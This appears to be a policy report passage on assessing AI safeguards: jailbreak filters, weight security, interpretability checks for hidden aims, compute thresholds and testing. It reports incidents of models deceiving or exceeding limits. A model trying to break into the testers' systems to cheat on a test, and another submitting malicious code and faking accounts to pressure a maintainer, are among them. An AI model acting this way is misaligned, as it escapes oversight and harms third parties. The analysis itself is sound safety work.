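The example findings on the virus filter used invented numbers. Developers have published enough real data to replace some of those numbers and to apply the same four questions (does it work, can it be done now, at what cost, and for whom) to less finished safeguards. Filters against dangerous biology and chemistry requests already run in commercial chatbots. Protection of model weights works against ordinary thieves but probably not against capable states. Tools for detecting hidden aims inside a model are new, and their developers don't rely on them alone.

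Most of the evidence comes from one developer, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The grades and sample findings are proposals, and no panel has issued them.

### Filters for biological and chemical requests

Anthropic published its first filters in early 2025. They are separate AI models that read a user's question and Claude's answer, and stop the exchange if it would help someone make a weapon. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* reports that in automated tests, attempts to get forbidden answers succeeded 86 per cent of the time without the filters and 4.4 per cent with them. The technical paper of the same name (Sharma and colleagues, 2025) reports that the filters added 23.7 per cent to the computing needed to run the model. It also reports that the filters raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations, a difference of about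 19 conversations, which is too few to be statistically significant.

The 4.4 per cent figure came from automated tests. It looks close to the level in the invented finding, but that finding required the filter to stop 95 of 100 attempts by skilled human testers.

A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared four versions. It counted a weakness as serious if a single attack method got detailed answers to more than five of eight test questions.

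| Version | Added computing cost (first version = 100) | Serious weaknesses per million test queries | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filters for questions and answers | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| One filter that reads both together | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Small filter first, larger one if needed | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Check on the model's internal activity first, larger filter if needed | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

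The added computation rose by half, then fell in the third version, which sent only about a tenth of traffic to the larger filter. In the fourth, a check that uses very little computation monitors Claude's internal activity as it writes and passes on about 5.5 per cent of traffic. Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the added computation at about 1 per cent. This fits the table, since 3.5 per cent of 23.7 is about 0.8.

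A panel reporting in early 2025 would have told governments that filters add about a quarter to running costs. A year later, that estimate would have been wrong by a factor of more than 20. The 1979 CFC studies contained the same mistake. Such errors are a good reason to put an expiry date on every cost figure.

The evidence that protection improved is weaker than it looks in the table. Testers found one serious weakness in the fourth version in 198,000 attempts. At the third version's rate they would have found 1.7 on average, so the difference could easily be luck. A more impressive result is that in roughly 1,700 hours, nobody got answers to all eight questions that were even half as detailed as an unprotected model's. Nobody in the paid testing programme had managed that with the third version either, but experts outside the programme did find general ways past its safeguards.

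The refusal figures should also be read carefully, because they are shares of all traffic. Suppose one question in 100 is about biology, and every refusal falls on a harmless biology question. A refusal rate of 0.05 per cent would then block 5 per cent of biology questions, enough for a university department to notice. Cunningham and colleagues found that the low-compute internal check, used alone, flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate filters did.

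Only the developer can see its real traffic, and it may know more about the filter's weaknesses than any outsider. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that in October 2026 the company met a goal of finding weaknesses internally at least as well as all the participants in its public reward programme combined. The company compared its automated system with rewards it had offered on its biological weapons filters between April and September. A panel should ask to see that comparison.

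The panel can check other things itself, without the developer's logs. The biologists in the working group could write 5,000 ordinary coursework and laboratory questions, keep them secret, and submit them to each chatbot from normal accounts. The cloud companies could run a similar filter and measure how much computing power it uses.

Not every company can use the cheapest kind of filter, which reads the model's internal activity. A small software company that builds on another firm's model usually can't see that activity, so it would have to rely on the developer's filter or pay for a separate one. Open-weight developers would still need a different safeguard for downloaded copies, and the panel would have to judge that safeguard on its own evidence.

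Suppose governments had required that outside testers fail to get detailed answers to a full set of test questions in 1,500 hours. A finding might read:

> Developers that run their own models can meet this level now. The panel grades the evidence for protection B. Paid outside testers spent about 1,700 hours trying to get past one developer's filter and failed, but that developer set the questions and graded the answers. The developer reports that the filter adds about 1 per cent to computing costs. That figure excludes the cost of building and testing the filter, and the panel has not audited it. The panel does not yet know how many harmless biology questions the filter blocks. The finding does not cover downloaded models, and it expires in six months. Four members would grade the evidence C until an independent team repeats the test.

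### Protecting model weights from states

A filter offers less protection if the developer guards the model's weights badly, because someone who steals the weights can run the model without the filter.

A common scale for this protection comes from the Rand Corporation and runs from SL1 to SL5. SL1 should stop amateurs, SL4 should withstand routine operations by the most capable state hackers, and SL5 should withstand their top-priority operations.

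When Anthropic (2026) announced a new version of its safety policy in February, it reported that its current safeguards, called ASL-3, had proved feasible at reasonable cost to the company, but it gave no figure. ASL-3, which Anthropic activated in May 2025, combines the filters with security controls and guards mainly against people with modest resources.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) recommends raising security to roughly SL4 across the industry once a model can replace the scarce experts whom a well-funded team would need to develop new biological or chemical weapons. On its own, Anthropic promises only protections at least as strong as ASL-3, applied to more kinds of misuse.

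SL5 is further away. Anthropic quotes Rand's judgement that it is "currently not possible" and will probably need help from national security agencies. Rand's older mistake is a reason to treat that judgement as provisional. For models that could automate AI research, Anthropic also recommends internal controls that even its own chief executive could not get round, and it plans "moonshot" research projects on security. Because Anthropic still needs research to reach this level of security, it can't give a reliable date for it.

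The required level of security also depends on who signs an agreement. Anthropic would base it on the strongest likely attacker outside any credible safety regime, and developers inside such a regime would not have to treat each other as threats. A treaty that included the most capable states could therefore make adequate security easier to reach. Governments may doubt this because treaty partners do spy on each other, so a panel should judge feasibility both with and without counting treaty members as possible attackers.

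Security is the hardest of the three safeguards to check from outside. The developer knows who can access the weights, how many copies exist and what happened when someone last tried to break in, but it has good reason not to publish these details because they would help a thief. A lack of reported thefts is weak evidence that the weights are secure, since a skilled thief would try to leave no trace.

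Developers' assurances aren't enough to judge whether a safeguard is feasible. Over the summer of 2026, Claude models in security tests gained unauthorised access to real computer systems, in three cases because of a configuration error in an outside company's test environment. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents partly to "a failure of operational security". Nobody stole any model weights, but a written security policy doesn't reveal mistakes of this kind.

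A panel could send a few inspectors with security clearance, pay a specialist team to attempt a break-in, and publish only the level met and the date. There may soon be a precedent for giving outsiders this kind of access. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a plan to place evaluators from several outside organisations inside the company, with access comparable to its own risk assessment teams'. Some governments would still refuse foreign inspectors access to a model they regard as a military asset. The panel might then have to accept a report from a national agency and give it a lower grade.

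Open-weight developers can protect a model's weights from theft only until they release the model, because anyone can then download them. A rule requiring any level of protection for the weights would therefore ban the publication of every model it covered. Governments may want such a ban for some models, but they should decide on it openly, and a panel should point out this effect before they adopt the rule.

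> Large developers can now protect weights against opportunistic thieves, at a cost that one developer calls reasonable but has not published (grade C). No developer has shown the panel that it meets SL4 (grade D), and the panel cannot say when one might. SL5 is not currently possible and would require help from governments. If governments judge that a model needs SL4, it cannot be adequately protected against state theft today. A model whose weights are published cannot meet any security level.

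### Checking a model's internal workings for hidden aims

Developers also worry that a model may pursue an unintended aim and conceal it. The easiest check is to read what the model writes, including the reasoning many models write out before they answer. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) explains why this check may stop working. Claude Mythos 5.2, a recent model, is much better than earlier ones at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the reasoning of its GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of an earlier model.

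Interpretability researchers try to read the model's internal activity instead. This activity is long lists of numbers that people can't interpret directly. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) built a tool that turns the numbers into text. One part writes a description of the numbers, and another tries to rebuild them from the description alone. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt numbers match the originals, so the description has to carry real information. Training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being true, so the team checked their main results by other methods.

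They used the tool before the release of Claude Opus 4.6 and found cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. In a separate exercise, AI agents had to work out what was wrong with a model that researchers had deliberately given a bad goal. The agents did better with the tool than without it.

These results are promising, but nobody knows the tool's error rate on aims that researchers did not plant. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* lists a similar study from January 2026, in which the company's pre-release checks caught a model trained to sabotage it openly. A model that hides its sabotage would be a harder and more relevant test.

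Lindsey argues that safety work already needs such tools, and that improving, evaluating and deploying them has become more urgent. His team at Anthropic used to aim for a full understanding of how models work, but now concentrates on safety research that should be useful within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change, which Smith and seven co-authors explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025). OpenAI uses checks on internal activity as the first of several layers of monitoring, according to its *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026). The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is cautious about monitoring in general. Its *Technical primer* (2026) warns that the limits of many techniques are poorly understood and that some of the most useful ones could degrade.

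The amount of computation needed depends on the kind of check. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a simple check for one known danger needs about 377,000 operations per word fragment on a mid-sized open model, about 21,000 times fewer than the 8 billion needed for a small separate filter. The tool that writes descriptions must need far more computation than the simple check, because each of its two parts starts as a copy of the whole model. It can find problems that nobody thought to look for, so a panel should not present the simple check's figure as enough to cover both kinds of check.

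Only the developer of a closed model has access to its internal activity, training records and false alarm count. Outsiders have so far relied mainly on what developers write. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) rates severe hidden misalignment across all situations as very unlikely, but lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was written for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto or redact the review, though it removed nothing and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. A review based only on a developer's report can find bad arguments in it but can't detect missing records.

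A panel could get better evidence from a blind test. An outside team would take ten copies of a model, train hidden aims into five of them, and ask the developer which copies had been changed. A developer that marked every copy as suspicious would catch all five but also raise five false alarms, so the panel would have to report both numbers. The outside team would need access to the model's weights, probably on the developer's own computers.

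Open-weight developers are in the best position here. Anyone can examine a published model, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues released their code along with trained versions of the tool for popular open models. However, a finding would cover only the version the developer published. Someone can retrain a downloaded copy to have new aims, and the developer can't monitor what that copy does.

> Checks on a model's internal activity are feasible now as an extra alarm for developers that run their own models. The evidence is grade C because the developers that use the checks also tested them. Using the checks to prove that a model has no hidden aims is not technically feasible (grade D), and the panel cannot say when it might be. Simple checks cost almost nothing to run, but the panel has no reliable cost estimate for tools that describe internal activity in words. Developers of open-weight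 models can check a model before release but cannot monitor downloaded copies.

### "Not feasible yet" and "not required"

A government could easily take the finding on weights as a reason not to regulate their security, on the grounds that a rule shouldn't require SL4 if it is out of reach.

Something like this has already happened with Anthropic's voluntary policy. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the company publicly committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. It replaced that commitment in February 2026. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, SL4 became a recommendation to the industry, and Anthropic dropped its promise to pause if it couldn't put the required measures in place in time. The change did not weaken any safeguard already in use.

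Anthropic openly argued that if one careful developer stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace. It also considered defining its higher safety levels so that it could easily comply, but rejected this because it would defeat their purpose. That was the more honest choice, and anyone who reads the policy can now see the gap. But the company had promised to stop work if a measure was not in place, and it now only hopes that everyone will adopt that measure.

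"Not feasible" can mean that nobody knows how to do something, as with SL5. It can also mean that a company could do it but would fall too far behind its rivals, and a rule that binds all of them might remove that obstacle. A panel should therefore judge feasibility twice, once for a company acting alone and once for all developers under a common rule. It should also avoid the bare phrase "not feasible", which readers could mistake for an exemption, and instead say, for example, that no developer can do this today and that three specific things would have to change first.

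### Cheap measures

The opposite mistake is to endorse a measure because it costs little. Companies can afford a filter that adds 1 per cent to computing costs, governments can announce it, and a panel can easily agree on it. But the filter does nothing about stolen weights, downloaded models or a model with aims of its own.

A safeguard that is cheap for the developer may also burden someone else. The latest filter needs about an eighth of the computing of the previous version, which saves the developer money, but it refuses a slightly larger share of traffic, and users whose questions it blocks get no answer. Reading a model's written reasoning costs even less, but according to Lindsey, developers may learn less from it with each new generation of models.

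The panel could settle its grade for a measure's effectiveness before members see any cost figures. It could also end each favourable finding with a line on which dangers the measure does not address.

### When no safeguard is adequate

Sometimes a panel will have to report that nothing it examined is good enough. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI came close to doing so in September 2026, when it left open whether today's safeguards will still work once AI agents can understand them and plan around them.

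The ozone treaty limited the activity causing the harm. For example, industrialised countries stopped making halons even though they had no perfect replacement. People disagree about whether governments should treat AI the same way.

Supporters argue that if developers can't make a model safe, they should hold it back. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), writes that the risk of losing control depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to do so. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reports that the company acted on this in November by postponing a model to strengthen safeguards against unauthorised hacking, and that Amodei might extend the delay if progress was unsatisfactory by January. Anthropic also urged the US government to provide for pauses in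 training. Waiting for better evidence is also risky, since the UN panel has warned that clear evidence may come too late to act on.

The first objection to a limit is competition. Anthropic argues in its own policy that a pause by one developer could leave the world less safe, because that developer would lose its ability to do safety research. It does promise to delay a highly capable model if it has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. The argument applies only to a developer pausing alone, so Anthropic can consistently make it while asking for a rule that binds everyone. But such a rule needs governments, and Anthropic concedes that policy has moved towards competitiveness and economic growth. A limit would also postpone benefits, such as new medicines, that may not be available any other way.

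Another practical objection is that a limit on AI needs a test for which models are too dangerous, which is harder than having a customs officer weigh a cylinder of halon. Anthropic found its own capability levels far more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could not show that the risk was low, but passing those tests was not enough to show that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial to settle the matter, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time the trial ended.

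In one respect, the halon ban is a better precedent for an AI pause than these objections suggest. The ban on production was tolerable because owners could keep using the halon they had. A pause in training would likewise leave existing models running, so hospitals and companies would lose only future improvements. The precedent is weaker on cheating, because a country that broke an AI pause might gain a military lead, while one that broke the halon ban gained only a little fire-fighting gas. Governments would therefore have a much stronger reason to distrust each other, which makes verification the weakest part of the case for a limit.

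A panel that followed TEAP's rule against recommending policy could not tell governments to pause, but it could do more than report that no adequate safeguard exists. It should name the models concerned, the level of protection that governments set, and how far the best available measure falls short. It should then assess possible limits, including delaying release, restricting access and halting training, using the same four questions it applies to any other measure. For state theft of a highly capable model, it might report that developers can delay release now at a known cost in revenue, but that a delay would not protect weights already on the developer's servers. Only a decision not to train the model would avoid that risk, and the panel would have to say whether anyone could verify that the developer had kept to it.

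## Judging whether compute thresholds are feasible

Before governments can delay or restrict dangerous AI models, they have to specify which models they mean. Several have done so with compute thresholds, which cover models trained with more than a set number of operations.

A panel judging a compute threshold would have to find out whether regulators in different countries can verify how much compute a training run used, and whether the threshold still identifies the models that matter. Verification looks achievable for large training runs if developers cooperate. Making sure the threshold keeps identifying the right models is much harder, because the compute needed for any given ability keeps falling and nobody knows how fast.

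### How developers count

A language model learns by adjusting its parameters as it processes fragments of text called tokens. Training many models takes about six floating-point operations (FLOP) per parameter for each token, so a developer can estimate training compute by multiplying the number of parameters by the number of tokens and then by six. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give the example of a model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, which takes about 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP.

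A developer can also calculate training compute from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they ran, their top speed, and the share of that speed they reached. Another of the Commission's examples took 370,000 chip-hours on Nvidia H100s, each of which can perform 989 trillion operations a second. At half that speed, the total is 6.5 × 10^23 operations. At the same speed, 10,000 H100s would need nearly eight months to reach 10^26.

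Lawmakers like compute thresholds mainly because regulators can apply them before a model is trained. Nobody can test the abilities of an untrained model, but its developer has to choose its size and reserve the chips in advance. The EU therefore expects developers to estimate training compute before the main training run, and to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will exceed the threshold.

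Large runs are also hard to hide because they need thousands of specialised chips from a few suppliers. In *International Agreements on AI Safety*, Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) reviewed treaty proposals and found that most rely on compute thresholds, partly for this reason.

### The thresholds in law

| Law | Training compute | Revenue condition | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Over 10^25 FLOP | None | Fines possible since 2 August 2026 |
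| California's SB 53 | Over 10^26 operations | Fuller duties above $500 million a year | Enacted September 2025 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Over 10^26 operations | Same as California | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Over 10^26 operations | Same as California | Safety frameworks due from 2028 |

The EU amended its AI Act in July 2026 but kept the 10^25 threshold, according to the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 51*. A model above the threshold is presumed to pose "systemic risk", and its developer must test it, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from hackers. The developer can argue that the model is less capable than the presumption implies, but not that safeguards have made it safe. The Commission can apply the same duties to a model below the threshold.

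California sets two tiers of requirements for AI developers, according to the text of *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) in AGORA, an archive of AI laws. Any developer that trains a model using more than 10^26 operations must publish basic information about new models and report critical incidents. Only developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year must also publish a safety framework and summaries of their risk assessments.

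New York originally planned to cover models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million in computing. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, the final version uses California's definition instead. The governor signed the amendment making this change in March 2026. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* confirms that Illinois uses the same compute and revenue figures.

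### Can regulators check the count?

The same training run can have different compute totals under these laws. The EU counts the computation a developer uses to generate private training text, even text it throws away. The EU excludes tests, failed experiments, and the training of the "parent" model in distillation, a method that trains a smaller model on a larger one's output. The state laws count fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) but don't mention distillation or generated text.

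Distillation could allow a capable model to fall below a compute threshold. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an early example called DistilBERT kept 97 per cent of its parent's abilities and needed 3 per cent of the parent's training compute. If a developer uses 2 × 10^26 operations to train a large model and distils it at the same ratio, the small model takes 6 × 10^24 operations. That is below the EU's threshold, unless generating the training text adds enough compute to exceed it. DistilBERT dates from 2019 and was tiny by today's standards, so the ratio may not hold for the most advanced models.

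Fine-tuning by another company raises a different problem. In the EU, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on the developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, according to Freshfields, a law firm. For a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations, that means more than 10^25. California counts the original training run and later fine-tuning together, but it defines a "frontier developer" as someone who has used, or intends to use, enough computing power to cross the threshold. It isn't obvious whether a company that lightly fine-tunes another firm's model meets that definition.

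A common counting rule would settle these questions, and writing one is probably the easiest useful job a feasibility panel could do. The work is technical and needs little secret information.

Checking developers' figures is harder. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that the threshold rules it reviewed, including the EU's, all rely on self-reporting by developers, which no regulator has an independent technical way to verify. The Commission also accepts estimates within a 30 per cent margin of error. A developer that reports 8 × 10^24 in good faith may really have used 1.04 × 10^25, which is above the 10^25 threshold.

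Cloud companies' records could help show whether a developer crossed a threshold, though this is an inference. They show how many chips a customer used and for how long, which is enough to calculate the most operations the chips could have performed. If a developer rented 5,000 H100s for 100 days, that maximum would be 4.3 × 10^25. The total would stay below California's threshold even if the developer doubled the chips' speed by using less precise numbers. But it would exceed the EU's threshold if the chips ran at a quarter of their top speed, so the EU would need to ask more questions.

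An inspector could also compare the two ways of counting. Suppose a developer reports training a model with 200 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, which takes about 1.8 × 10^25 operations. That should take about 10 million H100-hours if the chips run at half their peak speed. If the cloud records show 25 million, the developer should explain the other 15 million, which may have gone to permitted experiments or to a model it didn't mention.

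Many large developers own data centres, so no outside cloud company holds records of their computing use. Inspectors would need to visit the data centres, or rely on chips that keep a tamper-resistant log of their own use. A developer could also split a training run between countries, so regulators would have to share records that some governments regard as secret.

International proposals differ greatly in how much hardware they would monitor. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals, four of which give numbers. These four would ban training runs above limits that range from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. One would also monitor clusters as small as 16 H100s. In about two weeks, a cluster of that size could reach 10^22 FLOP, the level at which that proposal starts to regulate training. Monitoring such small clusters would mean tracking a lot of ordinary university equipment.

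On the panel's proposed scale, developers' own counts of compute should get a C because nobody outside has confirmed them. Counts for large runs could reach a B fairly soon if developers opened their records to inspectors. Finding small runs that someone is trying to hide would get a D.

### How fast the number goes out of date

Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) estimated that the computation needed to reach a fixed level of language-model performance had halved about every eight months since 2012. At that rate, a level of performance that needed 10^26 FLOP would need 10^25 about 27 months (3.3 halvings) later.

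The eight-month figure is probably too long now. It comes from a study of 231 models released between 2012 and 2023. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives the study's estimate as 8.4 months, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3.

Anson Ho's estimate, published by Epoch AI in February 2026, is the most useful recent one because it tries to include the later stages of training that have driven much recent progress. Ho's best guess is that the computation needed falls tenfold every year, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. Ho says this guess might change from day to day.

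MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives a higher estimate, but its headline figure depends on weights its author chose subjectively, and the median of the same data is about 16-fold a year. At the low end, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) reports small training experiments whose results imply a fall of about 2.2-fold a year at 10^23 FLOP, though this estimate excludes improvements in training data.

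| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute needed | Time from 10^26 to 10^25 |
|---|---|---|
| Ho, low end | 2-fold | 40 months |
| *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* | 2.2-fold | 34 months |
| Halving every eight months | 2.8-fold | 27 months |
| Ho, best guess | 10-fold | 12 months |
| Ho, high end | 50-fold | 7 months |
| MIRI, headline figure | 60-fold | 7 months |

California enacted its threshold in September 2025. On Ho's best guess, an ability that needed 10^26 operations then would need 10^24 by September 2027. A thousand H100s could do that in a little over three weeks, for about $1.1 million at an assumed $2 per chip-hour. But across Ho's range, the ability could need anywhere from 4 × 10^22 to 2.5 × 10^25 operations, so a finding that gave only the best guess would badly mislead governments.

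The estimates are poor because developers often keep their training compute secret, and tests of ability become too easy before anyone can use them to track progress for long. Ho also admits that one of his papers assumed all developers were equally efficient at any given time. A critic calculated that, because of this assumption, the true rate of progress could be as much as nine times slower than the paper estimated.

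A panel also cannot safely apply one rate of improvement to every developer. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* suggests that improvements help large training runs much more than small ones. Over ten years, the gain at 10^16 operations may have been only 20-fold, whereas the 2024 study estimated an overall gain of 22,000-fold. Some gains also come from distillation, which requires someone else to have trained the large model first. The fall in the table may therefore be a better guide to how quickly followers catch up than to what a small company could achieve alone.

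### Should the threshold rise or fall?

*The Closing Window* (2026) argues that governments that want to control a particular dangerous ability have to keep lowering the compute threshold. It warns that compute rules would probably become unworkable if a single consumer chip were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model.

If governments want a compute threshold to cover only the most advanced models, they have to raise it as training compute grows. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates that training compute for the largest models has grown about fivefold a year. At that rate, it would rise from 10^26 to 10^27 FLOP in 17 months. In median projections from April 2025, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecast that 165 models would exceed 10^25 FLOP and 81 would exceed 10^26 FLOP by the end of 2028.

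Present laws mostly push thresholds up as the leading models improve. The Commission reads "high-impact capabilities" as those of the most advanced models at the time, and California's reviewers must keep its definition at the frontier. A model as dangerous as today's best could therefore drop out of these rules in a few years just because better ones exist. A panel should report both the compute of the leading models and the compute needed for each dangerous ability, and make governments choose which one to base their rules on.

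### Computation spent when a model is used

Training compute also excludes the computation a model uses after training. Many models give better answers when they reason for longer, which takes more computation each time someone uses them. *Beyond Training* (2026) found that none of the threshold laws it reviewed attaches any duty to this computation.

Computation in training and computation in use are partly interchangeable. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cites an estimate that a developer can cut the computation a model needs in use about tenfold by using 10 to 100 times more computation in training. If the trade also works in reverse, a developer could train a model with 2 × 10^25 operations or fewer instead of 2 × 10^26, which would put it below the state thresholds, and compensate by using ten times as much computation per answer.

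Developers also move computation between stages of training. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, GPT-5 ranks below the older GPT-4.5 in total training compute because OpenAI put more effort into the later stages of training a smaller model.

A second threshold, for the computation used to run a model after training, would be hard to implement because cloud companies would have to monitor thousands of customers instead of a few training runs. A panel could more easily ask developers to report a model's test results at several levels of computation, such as the normal amount, ten times that and a hundred times that.

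### A weighting like the ozone treaty's

The ozone negotiators had a similar problem, because a tonne of one chemical can destroy far more ozone than a tonne of another. They gave each chemical a weight, called its ozone-depleting potential, relative to CFC-11, which has a weight of 1. A country multiplies its tonnes of each chemical by that chemical's weight, and the treaty limits the total for each group of chemicals.

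The scientific estimates behind these weights can change. By 1997, the estimate for methyl bromide had fallen from 0.7 to 0.4, which meant that 10,000 tonnes of it would do as much damage as 4,000 tonnes of CFC-11 rather than 7,000. The correction was large but didn't change the decision. Methyl bromide remained a priority, and its weight was still double the 0.2 at which US law required a phase-out.

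The parties can adjust the weights and the limits on chemicals already covered without a new treaty. They try to reach consensus first. Under the original rules, if that failed, a two-thirds majority of the parties voting could bind all parties, provided that majority accounted for at least half of consumption. Adding a chemical requires a formal amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it.

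A compute threshold could weight operations by how efficiently developers use them. Researchers call this measure "effective compute". If training became ten times more efficient between 2026 and 2027, a model trained with 10^25 operations in 2027 would count as 10^26 operations at 2026 efficiency.

The comparison fails because a molecule of methyl bromide does the same damage whoever makes it, while developers differ in their methods and data. A single weight would be too harsh on some developers and too lenient on others. Separate weights would require each developer to reveal its best methods, and every developer would have a reason to understate its efficiency. The uncertainty is also much larger than it was for methyl bromide. Ho's range covers a factor of 25 after one year and 625 after two.

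A simpler index would probably work better. A panel could choose a few dangerous abilities and publish, twice a year, the least training compute known to have produced each one. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) made a similar comparison by looking for later models that matched earlier ones with less compute. The panel would add a forecast range for the following year and correct it when new models appeared.

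The panel should not be able to change the threshold, because the choice determines which companies have legal duties and the evidence leaves much room for judgement. In the EU, the Commission can change the number through a delegated act, which is faster than passing a new law. California's Department of Technology must recommend any updates by 1 January 2027 and every year thereafter, but the legislature decides. Some treaty proposals reviewed by Scholefield and colleagues would have governments meet at least once a year, while other researchers want reviews every couple of months.

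Yearly meetings may be too infrequent if the right threshold can fall tenfold between them. The parties to an AI treaty could follow the example of the ozone phase-out schedules and agree in advance that a threshold aimed at a dangerous ability will fall to a third of its level every six months, unless they vote otherwise. That rate is close to Ho's best guess, and the schedule would keep the threshold falling even if a meeting deadlocked.

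### Keeping the threshold or replacing it

Supporters defend compute thresholds as a first filter, not a measure of danger. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that only a few companies can carry out the largest training runs, each once or twice a year, so a high threshold affects almost no one else. The threshold can also trigger an audit before training starts. The Commission accepts that compute is an imperfect proxy but considers it the most suitable one currently available.

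Critics can point to the GPT-5 example and to distillation as evidence that the filter will increasingly let the wrong models through. One alternative is to regulate companies by size, measured by revenue, which is easy to audit and doesn't change when someone invents a better training method. But revenue is a poor guide to how capable a particular model is. A new company could raise billions of dollars and train a very capable model despite having no revenue in the previous year. California's legislators acknowledged in SB 53 that models from smaller companies may one day pose a catastrophic risk and that this may require another law.

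The other alternative is to regulate models by what they can do. This is closest to what governments care about, and the EU already allows it alongside its compute threshold. But a regulator can't use it until somebody has trained the model and tested it well.

When California's reviewers recommend changes to the definitions, they too must consider how early a developer can tell that it is covered, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. Compute does well on the first two criteria. Revenue is easier to verify than compute, and capability tests currently do worst on all three.

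A panel would therefore have good reason to find compute feasible as a first filter but not as the only test. Revenue could determine how much paperwork a developer must do, and regulators could add a model below the threshold if it showed a dangerous ability. Including a harmless model is a much less serious mistake than missing a dangerous one. The harmless model's developer would have to file a notification and run some tests, or request an exemption, while the dangerous model might get no scrutiny at all. Governments that want a compute threshold would do better to set it low and keep the initial requirements light. Even at 10^25, the forecast of 165 models by the end of 2028 would mean reading 165 short notices.

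## Judging whether evaluation requirements are feasible

Once a model meets a threshold, somebody has to test it. Before calling a testing requirement feasible, a panel would need to know whether anyone can run the test in the time available, whether the result means what lawmakers assume, and whether there are enough independent testers.

A developer may be able to run a test overnight but learn very little from it, so whether a test can be run and whether its results are informative are separate questions.

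### A quick test and a slow trial

The quickest tests are automated. A tester gives the model a task, a program checks the answer, and the tester can repeat the test on the next version. By the end of 2025, the UK's AISI had spent two years testing leading models on subjects such as hacking, biology and chemistry, according to its *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025).

Even experienced testers get automated tests wrong. AISI once gave a model a hacking test that it had accidentally made impossible to solve. The model tried so persistently to cheat that it ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's own testing systems.

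In July 2026, AISI asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with internet access deliberately switched on and Anthropic's hacking safeguards switched off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the test and affected real people and organisations. In the most serious case, it submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI (2026) reports that this did no real-world harm, and that it has since improved its security. A rule requiring every developer to run such tests would also have to require them to build a sealed environment, and a panel should include that in the cost.

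Slow tests measure whether a model helps people do something dangerous. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind. The researchers recruited 153 people around Boston with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and gave them 39 four-hour sessions in a biology laboratory over eight weeks. They randomly assigned 76 participants to use the internet without AI. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety filters.

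Participants got safety training and a short course on using AI, but had to work out for themselves how to do five biology tasks that resemble the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) and five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent) completed the three core tasks. The difference is not statistically significant.

This is weak reassurance. The trial was designed for success rates of about 40 per cent with AI and 19 per cent without, but more than 20,000 hours of laboratory work produced nine successes. So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

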